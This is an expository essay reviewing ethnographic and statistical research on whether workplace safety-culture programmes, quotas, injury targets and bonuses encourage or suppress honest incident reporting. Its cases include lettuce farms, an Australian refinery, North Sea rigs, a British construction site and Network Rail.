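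Contamination is also hard to see. The trainers in Salinas asked everyone to rub in a lotion that glows under ultraviolet light, wash their hands and hold them under the lamp. Most people's hands still glowed around the nails and between the fingers, and some, including Baur's, glowed all over. Their job was to teach hand-washing, yet they would honestly have reported that their hands were clean.

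One workshop participant protested that aprons, sleeves and hairnets became too hot for workers at 90 or 95 degrees Fahrenheit (32 to 35 °C). Official advice was to stop work if it was too hot for protective clothing, but stopping would disrupt the schedule and might mean losing part of the crop, so some operators let crews work without the clothing. The trainers evaded the question of whether food safety came before the workers' welfare and repeated that the official policy should protect both.

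Managers knew about this repeated breach of the rules and could discuss it with other managers in a hotel conference room. Baur does not say whether anyone also recorded it in the harvest log, and a foreman would have good reasons not to. If he finds animal tracks, he can record both the tracks and the lettuce he discarded, whereas an entry saying that the crew took off their sleeves at noon and carried on would show a problem without a solution. Records kept for auditors plausibly contain more entries of the first kind than the second, but checking this would require comparing the logs with what happened in the fields.

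The training materials give workers mixed incentives. A kit from the Arizona version of the LGMA tells them not to improvise and to let their supervisor know immediately if they see something wrong. It also has trainers ask workers what would happen to their jobs if leafy greens caused an outbreak. The kit's answer is that the ranch would close and the industry would lay off workers, which would affect their families too. This gives workers a strong reason to wash, but it gives them a reason to report only if they think a report would prevent the outbreak rather than reveal it. If the greens have already left the field, workers may think it safer to stay quiet.

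One participant in Salinas recommended linking safety practices to money, for instance by cutting workers' pay when they violated company policy. Others gave small cash rewards or snacks for correct answers in training. The rewards do no obvious harm, but a worker who would lose pay for forgetting gloves has a reason not to report it. The crews were already vulnerable. Baur describes them as mostly immigrants, some without legal status, doing seasonal and often poorly paid work. A food safety manager at a large grower told him that many had only a third-grade or sixth-grade education, and she doubted their "critical thinking skills". Workers who sense that doubt may not expect her to take their reports seriously.

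*Harm to Table* (2025), the UCLA Labor Center's largely qualitative study of food processing in Los Angeles, lists a "culture of retaliation and harassment" among its main findings, alongside unsafe work and poor enforcement of food safety rules. It argues that bad working conditions lead directly to less safe food. The study does not test a safety-culture programme, but workers in the kind of workplace it describes would have little reason to trust an instruction to speak up.

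### From lawsuits to guarded speech

Two criminal cases formed the background to the leafy-greens trainers' work. In 2011 a Listeria outbreak linked to cantaloupes from Jensen Farms made 147 people ill, some fatally. US marshals arrested the two brothers who owned the farm. The brothers eventually received five years' probation, six months' home detention and $150,000 in fines, and 66 of the victims sued them. Federal prosecutors also charged top executives of the Peanut Corporation of America over a deadly Salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009.

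The opening speaker at a 2016 food safety conference cited both cases and warned that any outbreak linked to a product would now trigger a federal criminal investigation of the company. He asked the audience to consider the risk of going to jail for a food safety decision. According to Baur, a company could face a criminal negligence charge even if nobody there knew the product was contaminated.

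Baur's interviews suggest how such fear might make people less candid, though the evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. He observed the first step directly, which is that fear of lawsuits and prosecution had reached the managers and trainers he met. "Danielle", the food safety manager of an organic farm, told him that responsibility in the peanut case had gone down to the plant manager. She worried that she would share the blame if the owners made a decision she disagreed with. At a two-day course for organic producers in 2015, the trainers told the class that they would be "dead" if they ended up in court without written evidence.

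The next step, from fear to defensive record-keeping, also has good support, although mostly from what people told Baur. Danielle said she documented as much as she could and preferred emails to phone calls, so that she could later show what she had advised. "Henry", who managed food safety at another organic farm, said paperwork saved farmers who were in trouble. The organic trainers repeated an auditors' saying, "If it's not written down, it didn't happen." One participant in their course said he had signed up because he had been told he had to. Baur did not examine the emails or compare the records with events, so he could not tell whether defensive records were also inaccurate.

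Fear also changed how managers supervised people. Danielle struggled not to slip into what she called a "cop mentality". Henry said managers like him were acting "more like police", following employees around to see whether they complied. An LGMA auditor could arrive unannounced at seven in the morning and ask to see the operation, so everything had to be in order all the time. Unannounced audits are a sensible way to stop a farm from tidying up for a known inspection date. But workers are supposed to report their mistakes to the same managers who follow them around, and may now be less willing to do so.

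That last step is an inference, because Baur did not record anyone withholding a report. The chapter quotes managers, foremen, trainers and farmers, but no ordinary member of a harvest crew. Luis spoke to Baur after the food safety manager had called him away from the harvest, which may have made him less willing to complain about management. Other fieldwork, centred on a wholesale produce market in California, found that fear, frustration and legal threats could produce cynicism and distrust among people who grow, pack and deliver food. That makes guarded speech more likely, but the researchers did not measure reporting either.

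Legal liability could also encourage candour. A plant manager who may go to prison for selling contaminated food has a strong reason to find contamination early, and might reward the worker who reports it. Danielle's emails are also candid in a way. She wrote that she did not recommend what the owners wanted to do, which would be very useful to an investigator. Her emails are likely to cover the owners' mistakes completely and her own less so, but they still provide more evidence than a telephone call would.

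An investigator could find out which effect is stronger by comparing workers' confidential accounts with the farm's records before and after a prosecution or a new customer standard.

### Performing a safety culture

In Baur's own interpretation, which goes beyond liability, food safety culture solves a problem for the experts who write the standards. They cannot watch every field, and farms differ so much that growers need some freedom in how they apply the rules. The solution is to train people until they follow the standard script as though they had written it themselves. Baur calls this the "Prometheus-trick", after the Titan who gave fire to humans, because people appear to receive power over their work while the experts keep it.

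He retells a story from the LGMA's blog about a retail buyer who toured a produce company and told Drew McDonald, one of its vice-presidents, that he didn't believe the crews behaved that way every day. McDonald drove him up a hill and gave him binoculars. In the fields below, several companies' crews were taking the same precautions without knowing that anyone was watching. The LGMA had an interest in telling the story, but if it is true, the rules had become a habit. That is an achievement, and it probably prevents some illness. It isn't evidence of candour, because a buyer with binoculars can see whether workers wear gloves and hairnets, but not whether they mention a cut finger.

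Small farmers were more openly sceptical. At a workshop in Sebastopol, a trainer reassured a group of about 20 that a food safety plan meant little more than writing down what they already did. She advised them to "just say what you do" and "do what you say", since an auditor would compare the two. She also told them to record any animal tracks or droppings they found and what they did about them. This is good advice for an honest farmer and leaves room for reporting problems. But an auditor who checks only whether the plan matches the practice will not discover a hazard that neither addresses.

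At another meeting, for Latino farmers who had mostly worked as hired field hands, people asked who would do all the extra paperwork. They were already afraid of making someone ill, but they argued that large growers had written the rules for large growers' problems. When the organiser asked who was more likely to notice bird droppings on a lettuce, a person cutting by hand or a company harvesting by machine, they all said they were. They objected to being made to follow a system in which a completed form counted for more than what they could see for themselves.

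These farmers complicate Baur's theory a little. If the culture worked so thoroughly that people could not even imagine dissent, as he suggests, the farmers would hardly have dissented in front of a researcher. Baur acknowledges resistance, and his chapter gives many examples of it. The more modest conclusion is that people can follow a programme's rules while privately disagreeing with some of them, and that an auditor will see only the compliance. An employer who wants to know about hazards also needs to hear the disagreement, because some of it shows where the rules don't fit the work.

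### Hazards that nobody on the farm can report

In the spring of 2018, E. coli in romaine lettuce from around Yuma, Arizona, made at least 200 people ill and killed five. For a decade, growers there had followed almost the same rules as California's. In *Missing the outbreak for the germs*, Baur (2021) asks why the outbreaks continued and why the people in charge kept their authority despite them.

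The industry's explanation is that the science and technology have not caught up yet. Critics say that growers and regulators protect themselves from blame. Baur proposes a third explanation, which he calls institutionalised non-knowledge, in which the rules for collecting information also determine what nobody finds out. Investigators and auditors try to trace contamination back to a particular firm and ask what that firm did wrong. He argues that the danger comes from how the whole region farms, so it will not show up in any single firm's records. His explanation is hard to separate from the critics', because an industry avoiding blame would also prefer not to ask about causes that lie in how it is organised.

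Baur lists 34 multistate E. coli outbreaks between 1999 and 2019 that investigators linked to leafy greens. Five came before the 2007 agreement and 29 after it. But laboratories had also become much better at matching bacteria from patients in different states, so investigators could recognise outbreaks they would once have missed. Nobody knows how many outbreaks there would have been without the rules, so the increase doesn't show that the safety programme made salad more dangerous, or even that it failed to make it safer.

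If Baur is right, honest reporting inside the farm would still miss an important part of the problem. In the 2006 outbreak, the bacteria probably came from wild pigs or livestock near the spinach. A harvest crew could report every torn glove and unwashed hand without anyone learning about the cattle upstream. People who work the same land each season may well notice the cattle or a ditch that floods, but trainers with ten minutes to cover hand-washing are unlikely to ask them about either.

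## How do workers in other industries respond to safety programmes they did not choose?

Baur's account of the lettuce fields quotes no ordinary harvest workers. Researchers at an Australian refinery, on North Sea oil installations and on a large British construction site got closer to the people who were supposed to report incidents. They used ethnography or a similar method, in which a researcher joins a workplace for months or years and records what people do and tell each other. This can reveal what incident reports leave out, but not the rate of under-reporting.

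### A refinery whose safety team was meant to speak for the workers

For *An ethnographic investigation of the relevance of shop floor culture*, Leith (2003) spent 18 months at an alumina refinery where about 1,500 people worked. He gives its American owner the pseudonym Orco. He recorded 27 interviews, spent six months among the production crews in one part of the plant, and for a month kept the same 12-hour shifts as one crew of twelve. Orco and his university jointly funded the research, and many workers asked him whether this meant he was on management's side.

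Orco wanted a "zero-injury workforce". Its managers gave awards and distributed newsletters, videos and discussion notes for the short meetings at the start of each shift. They also tightened discipline, and one manager suspended a worker for four weeks without pay. At the same time they introduced behaviour-based safety, in which workmates watch each other do routine tasks and score them on a checklist. Managers promised not to discipline anyone for what the checklists revealed, but the crews found this promise hard to reconcile with the tighter discipline.

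Each crew could decide whether to take part, and after a year only about 30% had signed up. Those who did mostly used the checklists to point out faults in the plant rather than in each other's behaviour. When choosing from the list of causes on the computerised incident form, workers likewise usually picked the equipment or the organisation and rarely a colleague. Leith interprets this as partial resistance to a management that preferred to blame workers.

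The workers may also have been right to blame the equipment. The refinery was almost 40 years old, and the hot caustic soda it handled ran through pipes and machinery that constantly wore out and broke down. A tally of the causes on the forms would not show how far they reflected bad equipment rather than loyalty to workmates. Managers still learned about real hazards from the forms, so the workers were candid about some things even though they left others out.

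The crews also interpreted the company's messages in their own way. When one foreman reminded his crew to stop at stop signs, he said that somebody was looking out for it, not that stopping was safer. Workers often quoted Orco's rule that safety comes before production when they began negotiating over a task they did not want. They might then get maintenance staff to share the work, or leave it for the next shift. Some of the dangers they cited were surely real, but if workers also use "it's unsafe" to bargain, a foreman has a reason to discount it when somebody means it.

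They could do this because they expected to outlast their managers. The refinery had three managers in the 18 months of the fieldwork, and one supervisor was the fourth person in his job in four years. Almost half of Orco's own employees there had worked for the company for at least 15 years.

Some of what these long-serving workers knew contradicted the written procedures. One procedure required operators to drain a "screen box", a filter in the pipework, before opening it. Operators knew from experience that the box could still hold caustic liquid after it seemed to have drained, so they stood where they thought the liquid would not hit them. Reporting this would have helped new operators, but it would also have drawn attention to an improvised method, and managers disapproved of those. Stricter enforcement of procedures probably makes workers more reluctant to report that a procedure is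 wrong.

Leith also recorded an injury that a foreman, whom Leith calls Chris Jones, decided not to report. One night, caustic liquid flooded part of a building to the top of the low walls meant to contain spills. After fitters replaced a faulty valve, someone had to operate it, and Jones did not want to ask his crew to do this in such conditions. He did it himself, standing on a wheeled platform in the liquid, and cut his forearm. He described his method as perfectly safe but not by the book. He said that the cut was only a scratch and that reporting it would be too embarrassing if the crew found out.

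Jones mentioned being embarrassed in front of his subordinates, though he may also have feared his superiors because he had departed from procedure. A policy of not punishing honest error would do nothing about the embarrassment. His cut hardly mattered, but managers could have learned from a report that someone had to stand on a makeshift platform in caustic liquid to reach a valve.

The most unusual part of Orco's programme was its Safety Motivation and Communication team (SMAC). A former refinery manager had set it up about four years before the fieldwork so that shop-floor workers could run safety campaigns in their own words. By the time Leith arrived, a supervisor from the safety department chaired most of the meetings, and senior managers chose the themes, which included a campaign on obeying the rules. When the team planned a display about stripping off clothes soaked in caustic soda,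 one member suggested a naked mannequin. The discussion ended when the refinery manager at the time replied by e-mail that it might offend visitors.

Most workers Leith asked at random were mildly pleased by the campaigns, but many detested them. One team member from the crew he followed thought they were a waste of time. Leith concluded that SMAC had come to express views that neither the shop floor nor management recognised as their own.

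Auditors from Orco's Australian head office took a different view in 2003, calling the team a catalyst for a very good focus on safety. They rated the refinery's communication methods "excellent", a grade the refinery received in only two of 43 categories. The auditors may have met enthusiasts whom Leith missed. But an auditor can easily see that a team is busy, and would need much longer to find out whether workers think of it as theirs. In any case, SMAC's main job was to carry safety messages to the workforce, so even if it did that well, it would not necessarily have brought managers more bad news.

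### Concealment on North Sea oil installations

In the North Sea, the pressure for a safety culture came from outside the companies. According to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988 killed 167 people. The public inquiry's recommendations led to regulations, in force from 1993, that required operators to make a "safety case", a documented argument that they had their major hazards under control. In the opinion article *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, Charles Woolfson credits the inquiry with starting a new "safety culture" offshore but argues that this culture was struggling to take root. He cites sources who claimed that 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly when the Piper Bravo platform shut down.

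Woolfson complains that there was too little safety culture. Collinson (1999), in *Surviving the Rigs*, studied installations where safety culture was "all-pervasive" and the company also assessed each worker's performance. Workers there restricted accident reporting.

To explain this, Collinson argues for combining the ideas of two theorists. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued that people who know they may be under observation start to police themselves. The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to a performance in which people control what their audience sees. Foucault's idea alone might suggest that close monitoring makes workers obedient, so that they report everything they are told to report. Goffman's idea suggests that they will also learn what the monitors want to see and hide the rest.

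An appraisal system gives workers a strong reason not to report their own accidents. If a worker reports that he slipped on a wet stair, the company may fix the stair, which benefits everyone who uses it, but only he risks being marked down for carelessness. Emphasising safety may make him feel more obliged to report the slip, but it may also make the slip count for more when his manager assesses him. A company that becomes more serious about safety could therefore receive fewer reports.

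Offshore workers can easily keep quiet about a bruised hand or a dropped spanner that missed everyone, but not about a broken leg, because the injured person has to be flown ashore. So the incidents they conceal are probably mostly minor injuries and near misses, which companies hope to use as warnings of more serious accidents.

Collinson's finding does not show how much of the concealment was due to the safety culture and how much to the appraisals, because the workers were subject to both. Comparing installations with the same training and messages, but different rules on whether accidents affected appraisals, would help separate the two. If workers concealed accidents only where they affected appraisals, companies could keep the programme and change the appraisals. Bonuses tied to injuries raise a similar problem, because workers can lose money by reporting an injury.

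### What quotas did to the cards on a British construction site

*Problems with safety observation reporting* (Oswald, Sherratt and Smith, 2018) describes the contents of the many reports that managers received on a British civil engineering project worth more than £500 million. About 700 people worked there on average, and up to 1,200 at the busiest time. The lead researcher spent three years in the site's health and safety team, openly as an academic. He went on safety walks, sat in meetings, talked to workers and analysed the database of reports.

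Anyone on the site could fill in a small card or an online form. They ticked a box for an unsafe act, an unsafe condition or good practice, and chose one of 27 categories, such as lighting or work at height. They also described what they had seen and done. The safety team designed the system in good faith but did not train people to use it.

At first there were no targets. By March 2013 the client's interest in the system had spread down through senior management, and people were comparing sections of the project. Section heads began to set informal weekly targets, and the number of reports jumped. From then until July 2014 the site collected 3,956 reports. One worker told the researcher that some managers used the reports "as a league table".

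More than a quarter of these reports, 1,131, recorded good practice. The other 2,825 were mostly about access routes, tidiness, protective equipment, work at height and traffic. One safety adviser said of the results, "we could have predicted it from day one". Another complained that managers were pushing for numbers instead of quality, and that many of the cards were worthless.

Familiar hazards can still be dangerous, and the researchers note that falls from height are among the main causes of construction accidents. But the cards took time away from dealing with the hazards. One member of the safety team spent her days typing in the cards. When an adviser asked at a meeting how they could use the data to improve anything, nobody answered.

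The quota helps to explain why the cards were so predictable. A worker who needs another card by Friday can quickly report a colleague for not wearing gloves. Explaining that the schedule doesn't leave enough time to do a job safely takes longer, and it is riskier because it criticises a manager. Each card counts as one report. Ten cards about the same untidy walkway also raise the count, though they identify only one hazard.

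People could also fill in a card instead of acting. Those who see someone working at height without a harness should speak up at once, but one worker thought the cards gave people an excuse not to. Such a card reached the safety team too late to be of much use.

Some people used the cards against each other. Of the 697 reports of unsafe acts, 37% identified someone by name, employer or vehicle registration. Several were about people who enforced the rules, such as a security guard who had strayed off the walkway and a safety representative who had parked in a traffic route. A senior manager called such reports "an attack". Naming a company is not always malicious, since the safety team may need to know whose workers lack harnesses. A report written out of spite may also be accurate, but it isn't evidence that its author would admit their own mistakes.

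Many workers doubted that critical reports ever arrived. They originally had to hand their cards to a supervisor, and a worker safety representative said that people were afraid to. The safety team later put up a box that only it had the key to. Other representatives claimed that supervisors threw away the most negative cards. One asked, "what's the point in doing them if you can't do them honestly?" Another had looked for his own cards in the summary reports and not found them.

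Oswald and colleagues call these accusations very serious but do not establish whether they were true. The safety team could also recategorise a card or dismiss it as unrelated to safety, and most workers could not easily check the database to see what had happened. So a card could have disappeared without a supervisor binning it. Numbered cards with a stub for the worker to keep would have helped settle the question. But the suspicion did damage even if it was wrong, because a worker who expects a supervisor to bin his card has little reason to write it.

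The safety team was also wary of the reports. One adviser worried that if something went wrong, the HSE would use the many repeated warnings as evidence against the team.

### Why the same people report one thing and hide another

The refinery's crews reported faulty equipment but said much less about their own mistakes, so it would be a mistake to sort these workers into honest reporters, concealers and box-tickers. The share of noticed events that people report, p, differs between kinds of event, and a programme may raise it for one kind while lowering it for another.

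Suppose that workers notice 100 equipment faults and 100 mistakes of their own in a year, and report 80 of the faults and five of the mistakes. A new programme then encourages reporting but also punishes rule-breaking, and they report 95 faults and none of the mistakes. In this invented example, the total rises from 85 to 95, but managers lose their only information about mistakes.

Workers at the refinery seem to have reported most sincerely when they wanted something repaired and the report would not get a workmate into trouble. The foreman and the offshore workers kept quiet when a report could damage their own standing or record. On the construction site, workers handed in more trivial cards when people higher up compared the number of cards and paid less attention to their content. These conditions can overlap. A construction worker who was under pressure to hand in cards but also feared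 his supervisor could respond to both pressures by writing about somebody's missing gloves.

Crews reinterpreted messages most freely when they had worked closely together for a long time and the messages came from people who did not do the work. *Symbolic Interactionism in Safety Communication in the Workplace* (2013) compares the Orco material with a second ethnography, at an Australian rail operator. It argues that the regular, intense contact of high-pressure work helps workgroups form subcultures. Workers therefore weigh a newsletter from head office against what they hear from the same few people on every shift.

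The subculture may itself be good for safety. Walker (2009), in *A safety counterculture challenge to a "safety climate"*, studied a small group of men in the grain industry whose employer did not meaningfully reward participation or communication. Together, the men dealt with the need to work safely while keeping up production. Such a crew may look after its members well while telling management very little. That might not harm its members, but crews at other sites could not learn from what this crew knew.

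People at Orco were often more candid in conversation than on paper. The foreman told Leith about the cut he would not report. Over lunch, a young electrical technician from another Orco site told him that he had marked the wrong pump, in a row of four, as out of service for maintenance. Others then worked on a pump he had not marked, though nobody was hurt. Senior managers at the refinery first assured Leith that the meetings at the start of shifts were important for safety, but after he told them what he had found, they agreed that the meetings were mostly a sham. Leith had promised his interviewees confidentiality, he could not discipline anyone, and he had been around for months. A telephone line can offer the first two advantages, but not the third.

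Even a quota can lead to a useful conversation. Orco required its managers to talk to workers about safety a set number of times a week, which for one senior manager was three. On the day he spoke to Leith, one worker had told him there were no hazards in using a piece of equipment, while another had listed quite a few. He said he had also learned from these conversations that people in one area might be working to a lower standard at night than during the day. This is his own account, and he had an interest in defending the scheme. But someone who gets an empty answer in conversation can ask another question, which a card does not allow.

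### Were these unusually troubled workplaces?

Researchers may be drawn to places where something is wrong. The refinery had the worst safety record of Orco's Australian plants, although it compared well with similar plants run by other companies. The company and the university had already agreed on the site, so Leith did not choose it. The construction researchers came across the report system's problems by chance, during a wider study of unsafe acts.

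That doesn't remove the bias entirely, because researchers also choose what to write about. A reporting system that works without conflict gives an ethnographer less material than one in which people accuse each other of destroying the cards. So the three studies show that these responses occur and suggest why, but they don't show how common they are.

These studies also do not show what would have happened without a programme. The construction site offers the closest comparison, because it had the same cards before the section heads set their targets. The jump in the number of reports in March 2013 is therefore good evidence that targets produce reports. But Oswald and colleagues analysed the content of the reports only from that month onwards. Their evidence that the targets made the cards more trivial comes from what people on the site told them, and some of the earlier cards may have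 been just as trivial. They also did not examine whether the system reduced accidents.

Recorded incidents and injuries at the refinery fell while Orco was trying to change its culture, and managers took this as proof that the programme worked. It may have worked, and Leith himself hypothesised that official safety communication improved workers' awareness, attitudes and behaviour, though he thought shop-floor culture strongly affected how they received it. But the fall might also reflect better equipment or less reporting. Foremen were probably hiding embarrassing cuts long before anyone spoke of a safety culture, so the programme cannot be blamed for all the silence Leith found.

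### What differed where workers trusted the programme

The best example in these studies of a programme that won goodwill is SMAC in its early years. Its founder, whom Leith calls Eduardo Marcuse, ran the refinery at the time and had seen a similar team elsewhere. He asked the longest-serving safety representative, whom he described as an independent thinker with a mischievous personality, to lead the team. They agreed how it would get time, money and support, and that its members' own jobs would not suffer. Marcuse wanted the team to provoke discussion and even controversy.

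Years later, people still remembered some of the team's work with affection. One display at the main gate showed a man dangling from a crane one day and buried head first in the road the next. In summer, the team also drove round the refinery handing out cold drinks to remind people to keep drinking in the heat. The drinks gave workers something they wanted straight away, which is rare in a safety campaign.

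The programme still came from the top, since a refinery manager proposed and paid for it. It stood out because he let workers decide what to tell each other and how, and gave them time off their usual duties to do it. His successors praised the team and promised it money, but they also vetted its jokes, and its members found it harder to get time away from their jobs. Leith arrived after the best years and relied on the memories of people who included the founders, so the early SMAC may not have been quite as popular as Leith's account suggests.

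Firms that have to prove they have a safety culture could find this kind of freedom harder to grant. In *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell report that regulators in North America increasingly expect construction firms to demonstrate a good safety culture in order to operate. The three researchers doubt that the concept can deliver what regulators want. A firm that had to satisfy such a regulator would probably prefer professional posters to homemade ones. One of Orco's communications staff already disliked the SMAC displays because they made the plant look untidy, but Leith thought their amateurishness showed workers that their own colleagues had made them.

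The goodwill workers showed towards SMAC was also a response to messages sent to them, and nobody measured whether it made them more willing to report. Oswald and colleagues cite two more relevant examples from construction. In 2012 research for the HSE, Healey and Sugden named trust as one of eight key factors in the good safety record of the London Olympic Park project, so workers on a large building site need not be as suspicious as those on the site with the cards. In a 2010 case study, Cambraia, Saurin and Formoso found that near-miss reports increased when workers were consistently and formally involved in the process.

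Reports also increased under the quota, but Cambraia and colleagues found that accident rates fell as the site identified more near misses. Filling in cards just to meet a target probably would not reduce accidents, although under-reporting could also lower the recorded rate.

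## Do injury targets, bonuses and zero-accident goals suppress reports?

The section heads on the British construction site set targets for more reports, but many other programmes reward low numbers of injuries. Employers give bonuses or prizes for months without a recorded injury, customers look at injury rates before awarding contracts, and large construction companies advertise a goal of zero accidents. These practices give people a reason to work more carefully, but also a reason not to report their injuries.

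### What one report costs a crew

A simple inequality describes the choice that an injured worker faces. The worker reports when

G > B + L

Here G is the good the worker expects from reporting, such as medical treatment at the employer's expense or the repair of a broken step. B is the blame the worker expects, from teasing to dismissal. L is the money the crew, including the worker, loses because of the report. Workers may care less about their crewmates' losses than about their own.

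Suppose each member of a 20-person crew gets $100 for a month in which no one on the crew has a recorded injury, and one of them sprains her wrist. Reporting it is worth $300 to her, and she counts the blame she would get as a $100 loss, so without the bonus she would report it. With the bonus, reporting also costs her $100 and her workmates $1,900. If she did not care about her workmates at all, she would still report the injury, because her losses would total only $200. But if a workmate's dollar matters even a tenth as much to her as her own, her losses total $100 + $100 + $190 = $390, and she keeps quiet. Her workmates can also add to the blame by criticising her.

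If a crew loses its monthly bonus once anyone reports an injury, further reports that month don't affect the bonus. Serious injuries are hard to hide, as on the offshore installations, so if bonuses or targets suppress reports, they should mainly suppress reports of minor injuries.

### The missing injuries at Network Rail

This pattern led to an investigation of Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks. Under the RIDDOR regulations, British employers must report major injuries, such as most broken bones, and lost-time injuries, which keep someone from their normal duties for more than three days. In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation questioned why Network Rail and its contractors were reporting only about one lost-time injury for every major one. After talks with the Unite union, Network Rail's chairman asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, to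 investigate.

According to RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), this kind of work should produce about three lost-time injuries for each major one. Using ratios between 2.7 and 3, RSSB estimated that the maintenance and infrastructure projects divisions had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries in five years, or 37% to 42% of the total.

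Some lost-time injuries were probably recorded as injuries too slight to be reportable. The number of these slight injuries per major injury rose from about 14 to 18. Directors had attributed the falling accident rate to improvements such as better gloves and a ban on stripping cables with Stanley knives. Those changes could have prevented lost-time injuries without affecting major ones, but they should also have prevented slight injuries.

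Later figures support this. In mid-2010 Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on the regulations. Over six four-week periods they recorded 801 minor injuries and classed 82 of them as reportable. In the same periods a year earlier they had recorded 835 but classed only 32 as reportable.

The size of the gap is less certain because the three-to-one ratio is a judgement. British construction employers reported about two lost-time injuries per major injury. Using that ratio would give a smaller gap, but those employers were probably under-reporting too.

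RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. The evidence for this is mainly what people told RSSB, because the quick recovery in reporting after a briefing has more than one possible explanation. The briefing may have corrected managers' misunderstanding of the rules, such as not counting people who came back on light duties. But managers also now knew that the regulator was watching, and Network Rail had stopped deducting league-table points for reported injuries, and both changes could have reduced deliberate concealment.

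The reviewers held 81 interviews and opened a confidential line. Of the 36 people who gave information through the line, 31 believed that injuries were going unreported. People with a complaint are more likely to use such a line, so this is not an estimate of how common under-reporting was. RSSB also learned that some line managers had deliberately not passed on the sheet advertising the line.

### Certificates, contracts and fear

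Network Rail introduced accident-rate targets in 2004, certificates for injury-free days in 2006 and, in 2007, a league table that ranked its 40 maintenance units on safety. The company had meant to improve safety, and RSSB found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told anyone to hide injuries.

In the 2009/10 table, a unit lost 50 points for each lost-time injury it reported. If the injury also stopped the unit from earning a certificate for 365 injury-free days, an average unit of 430 staff missed out on another 4,300 points. A unit close to earning a certificate therefore had far more points to lose by reporting an injury. Managers of the bottom ten units had to explain themselves to a director. When Network Rail recalculated the table without the points for injuries and certificates, one unit dropped from 29th to 38th place.

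Front-line staff told RSSB that the table would not stop them from reporting an injury, but their managers felt under great pressure. After each reportable injury, the injured person's team manager had to travel to London to see the director of maintenance. These meetings seem to have been general group discussions, but managers expected a reprimand. Some managers punished workers for reporting injuries, withholding their overtime or giving them bad shifts. Staff noticed that some senior managers' first question had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

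About 80% of the missing injuries were in the infrastructure projects division, where most injured people worked for contractors. In 2006, Network Rail had suspended one contractor, Carillion, from bidding for new work over safety concerns, including its accident rate. Some people in the industry believed Carillion had suffered partly for reporting honestly. A contractor might have only one or two reportable injuries a year, so a single report could put it over its target. Some companies had an unwritten policy of not reporting, and some injured workers received money to return on light duties before their absence became reportable. Many contract workers had no guaranteed hours, so an employer could punish them by not calling them again.

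Bonuses seem to have mattered less. SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) reports that Unite had been angry about bonuses for seven directors that partly reflected safety performance. But no Network Rail bonus depended directly on the accident rate. The rate did indirectly affect some managers' pay, though RSSB did not think this was a significant cause of under-reporting. In the inequality, the main obstacle was B, the threat to a person's job or a company's contract, rather than a crew's lost bonus.

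RSSB recommended that Network Rail keep measuring accident rates but stop using them as targets and remove any link to bonuses. It also argued that targets can work in a company that treats a missed target as a chance to learn. That may be true, but a company ordered to improve its safety culture is less likely to respond that way.

### Carpenters reported more where there were prizes

The crew example predicts that group bonuses reduce reporting. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, found no sign of this. They gave an anonymous survey to apprentices at union training schools in Chicago, St Louis and southern Illinois, and 1,020 filled it in, 85% of those they approached. Fewer than half said that people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time. The researchers' counts give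 these shares for different kinds of site:

| Practice on the current site | Injuries usually reported, sites with the practice | Injuries usually reported, other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for individuals without an injury | 56% | 45% |
| Prizes for groups with few reported injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards for supervisors | 47% | 47% |
| Discipline, or threats of it, for being injured | 24% | 48% |

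Prizes do not necessarily encourage reporting. Companies that offer them may take more care over safety in general, and sites with prizes were also more likely to have safety coaching. The apprentices estimated how often their colleagues reported injuries, and they could not count injuries that colleagues hid from everyone. The result for discipline has similar weaknesses. It comes from only 70 apprentices, and an employer who punishes people for getting hurt may also frighten them in other ways. Still, it fits the evidence from Network Rail that fear of punishment silences people more than the loss of a prize does.

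The apprentices' comments show that prizes can discourage reporting, as predicted. One described the attitude on sites with crew incentives as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Another thought only prizes made people try harder to be safe. A third had worked for a company that needed a record of no accidents to keep its contract with a major customer, and he had understood that he would lose his job over an injury. In a separate survey of 135 construction workers, covered in Safety+Health's *What keeps construction workers from reporting injuries?*, 27% admitted that they had not reported a work injury. Their reasons included fear of losing incentive prizes, fear that nobody would hire them again, and the view that small injuries were part of the job.

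Other research adds little. For its 2012 report *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found six studies from the previous decade on the effects of incentive programmes. Only two examined reporting, and neither found a relationship. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told GAO that rewards for low injury rates might discourage reports. Two studies are too few to rule this out, and expert opinion is not enough to establish it.

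GAO estimated from a 2010 survey that 22% of US manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates, while 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting safety improvements. Nearly 70% disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour, so punishment was a far more common risk than losing a prize. The Texas City refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates before the 2005 explosion, and the independent panel found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. That does not show that the bonuses caused the fear, but managers would not have learned of the fear or the conditions from the injury rate.

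### Do targets and zero policies prevent real injuries?

A target could suppress some reports and still be worthwhile if it prevented enough injuries. Managers at Network Rail earned league-table credit for inspecting sites and for keeping trains away from people working on the track, and both became more common in some places. The recorded rate of deaths and major injuries also fell, though much less than the recorded rate of lost-time injuries, so the work may have become somewhat safer while the records became less reliable.

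Lipscomb and colleagues describe a better example for the defenders, a university building project in Colorado. The project rewarded both workers and supervisors for low injury numbers, but it also penalised people for not reporting injuries and tried to remove hazards instead of relying on workers to be careful. It recorded quite a lot of minor injuries but few serious ones, the opposite of the pattern at Network Rail. This is a single site, and the other measures could explain its good results, but it shows that rewards for low injury numbers need not stop people reporting injuries.

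A zero-accident goal strengthens the incentive not to report, because a single report means failure. Deaths and life-changing injuries are hard to hide, so they can be used to test whether such a goal makes work safer even if it suppresses other reports. Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, compared four years of British accident data with the safety policies of major contractors. People working under a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to have a serious or fatal accident, though Sherratt and Dainty advise caution about this result.

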